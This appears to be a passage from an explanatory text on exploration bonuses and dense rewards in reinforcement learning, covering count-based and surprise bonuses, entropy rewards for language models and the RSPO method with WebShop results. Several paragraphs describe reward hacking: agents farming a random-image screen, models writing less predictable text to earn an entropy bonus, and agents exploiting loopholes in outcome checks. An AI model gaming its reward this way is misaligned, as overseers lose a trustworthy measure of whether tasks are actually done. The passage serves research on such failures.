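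The sparse reward remains, but the agent can now also collect a dense one without completing the task. Counting visits limits this problem in the corridor, because there are only eleven rooms and the bonus for each shrinks with repeated visits. Suppose the start room contains a screen that shows a new random image on every move, and the agent can stay and watch it. If the image is part of the state, every move counts as a first visit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, watching for all 100 moves earns 10, while completing the task earns only 1. A surprise bonus, which rewards errors in the agent's prediction of what it will see next, has the same flaw because random images never become predictable.

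Later methods change what counts as new. One rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, so a screen of random images soon stops producing reward because the predictions stop improving. Another trains several predictors and rewards the agent when their predictions differ. After enough random images, the predictions converge on the same average and the reward disappears. A third ignores anything the agent's actions cannot affect, which excludes the screen unless the agent has a remote control that changes the picture. Designers can also gradually remove the exploration bonus, or use it only to train a separate explorer whose discoveries the main agent learns from.

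Even if the agent doesn't farm a bonus for reaching new states, the bonus may not lead it to the goal when there are too many of them. Forty switches have about a trillion settings, and nearly all of them are new to the agent and useless for reaching the goal. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments, a bonus based on visit counts led to some progress on the sliding task and none on the other two.

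Almost every long text a language model writes is new, so counting how often each text has appeared would not guide exploration. Researchers often reward randomness in the choice of the next token instead. Qu and colleagues tried this on their hard problems. The model's choices became more and more random, but it solved about as many problems as with ordinary training. A model can earn this bonus by writing less predictable text, even if the text contains no new idea.

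### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

A dense reward can also be used temporarily. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started with a model that never passed every test for any puzzle in a family of programming puzzles. Partial credit for the share of tests passed soon stopped helping, when the rate of complete solutions was still below 1%. But those few solutions were enough for the model to learn from an all-or-nothing reward, and the final model solved nearly all the puzzles when it had several attempts at each.

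*RSPO* keeps the dense reward separate from the outcome reward. In each cycle, it copies the agent and trains the copy on the dense reward for three updates. The copy then attempts a batch of tasks, and *RSPO* replaces the dense rewards for those attempts with outcome rewards. The original agent trains for three updates on its own attempts, plus a small share of the copy's attempts with the highest outcome rewards. *RSPO* then discards the copy, along with any bad behavior it learned from the dense reward, and starts the next cycle with a new copy of the updated agent.

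The dense reward in WebShop comes from a 3-billion-parameter model that scores each step so that the scores add up to a prediction of the outcome. When GRPO trained an agent on this reward alone, the reward kept rising after the success rate had begun to fall. GRPO used only the total for each attempt, so the failure came from errors in the model's prediction of the outcome, not from how it divided credit among the steps.

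The table compares sources of extra attempts for a 1.5-billion-parameter agent in WebShop, averaged over three training runs.

| Extra attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 65.1% |
| The agent's own earlier attempts | 57.0% |
| A copy trained on the outcome reward | 64.1% |
| A copy trained on the dense reward (*RSPO*) | 70.6% |

The standard deviations are between four and six points, so the lead over GRPO could partly be chance. But *RSPO* also raised the average success rate in all 12 comparisons across two model sizes, three algorithms and two environments. It uses about 2.3 times as many rollouts as GRPO, including those for training the copy and collecting its attempts, so the number of updates understates the computation it needs. Training the copy on the outcome reward took the same extra rollouts but brought no improvement, so the gains seem to come from the dense reward.

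One way to measure exploration is to count how often the agent revisits the same states within a fixed window. Between steps 50 and 145, this count rose from 1,011 to 1,167 with GRPO and fell from 917 to 623 with RSPO. A lower count means the agent repeats itself less, but aimless wandering could also lower it, so RSPO's higher success rate is better evidence that the new states were useful.

Training the copy on the dense reward for too long removed the gain over GRPO. In a separate set of runs, three updates per cycle gave a success rate of 66.4%, while five or ten gave 61.7%, the same as GRPO. Adding a lot of noise to the dense reward also removed the gain.

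*RSPO* protects the final agent from errors in the dense reward but not from errors in the outcome reward. If the final check has a loophole, a copy that explores more widely has more chances to find it. *RSPO* would then train the agent on the attempts that exploit the loophole, because they have the highest outcome rewards.
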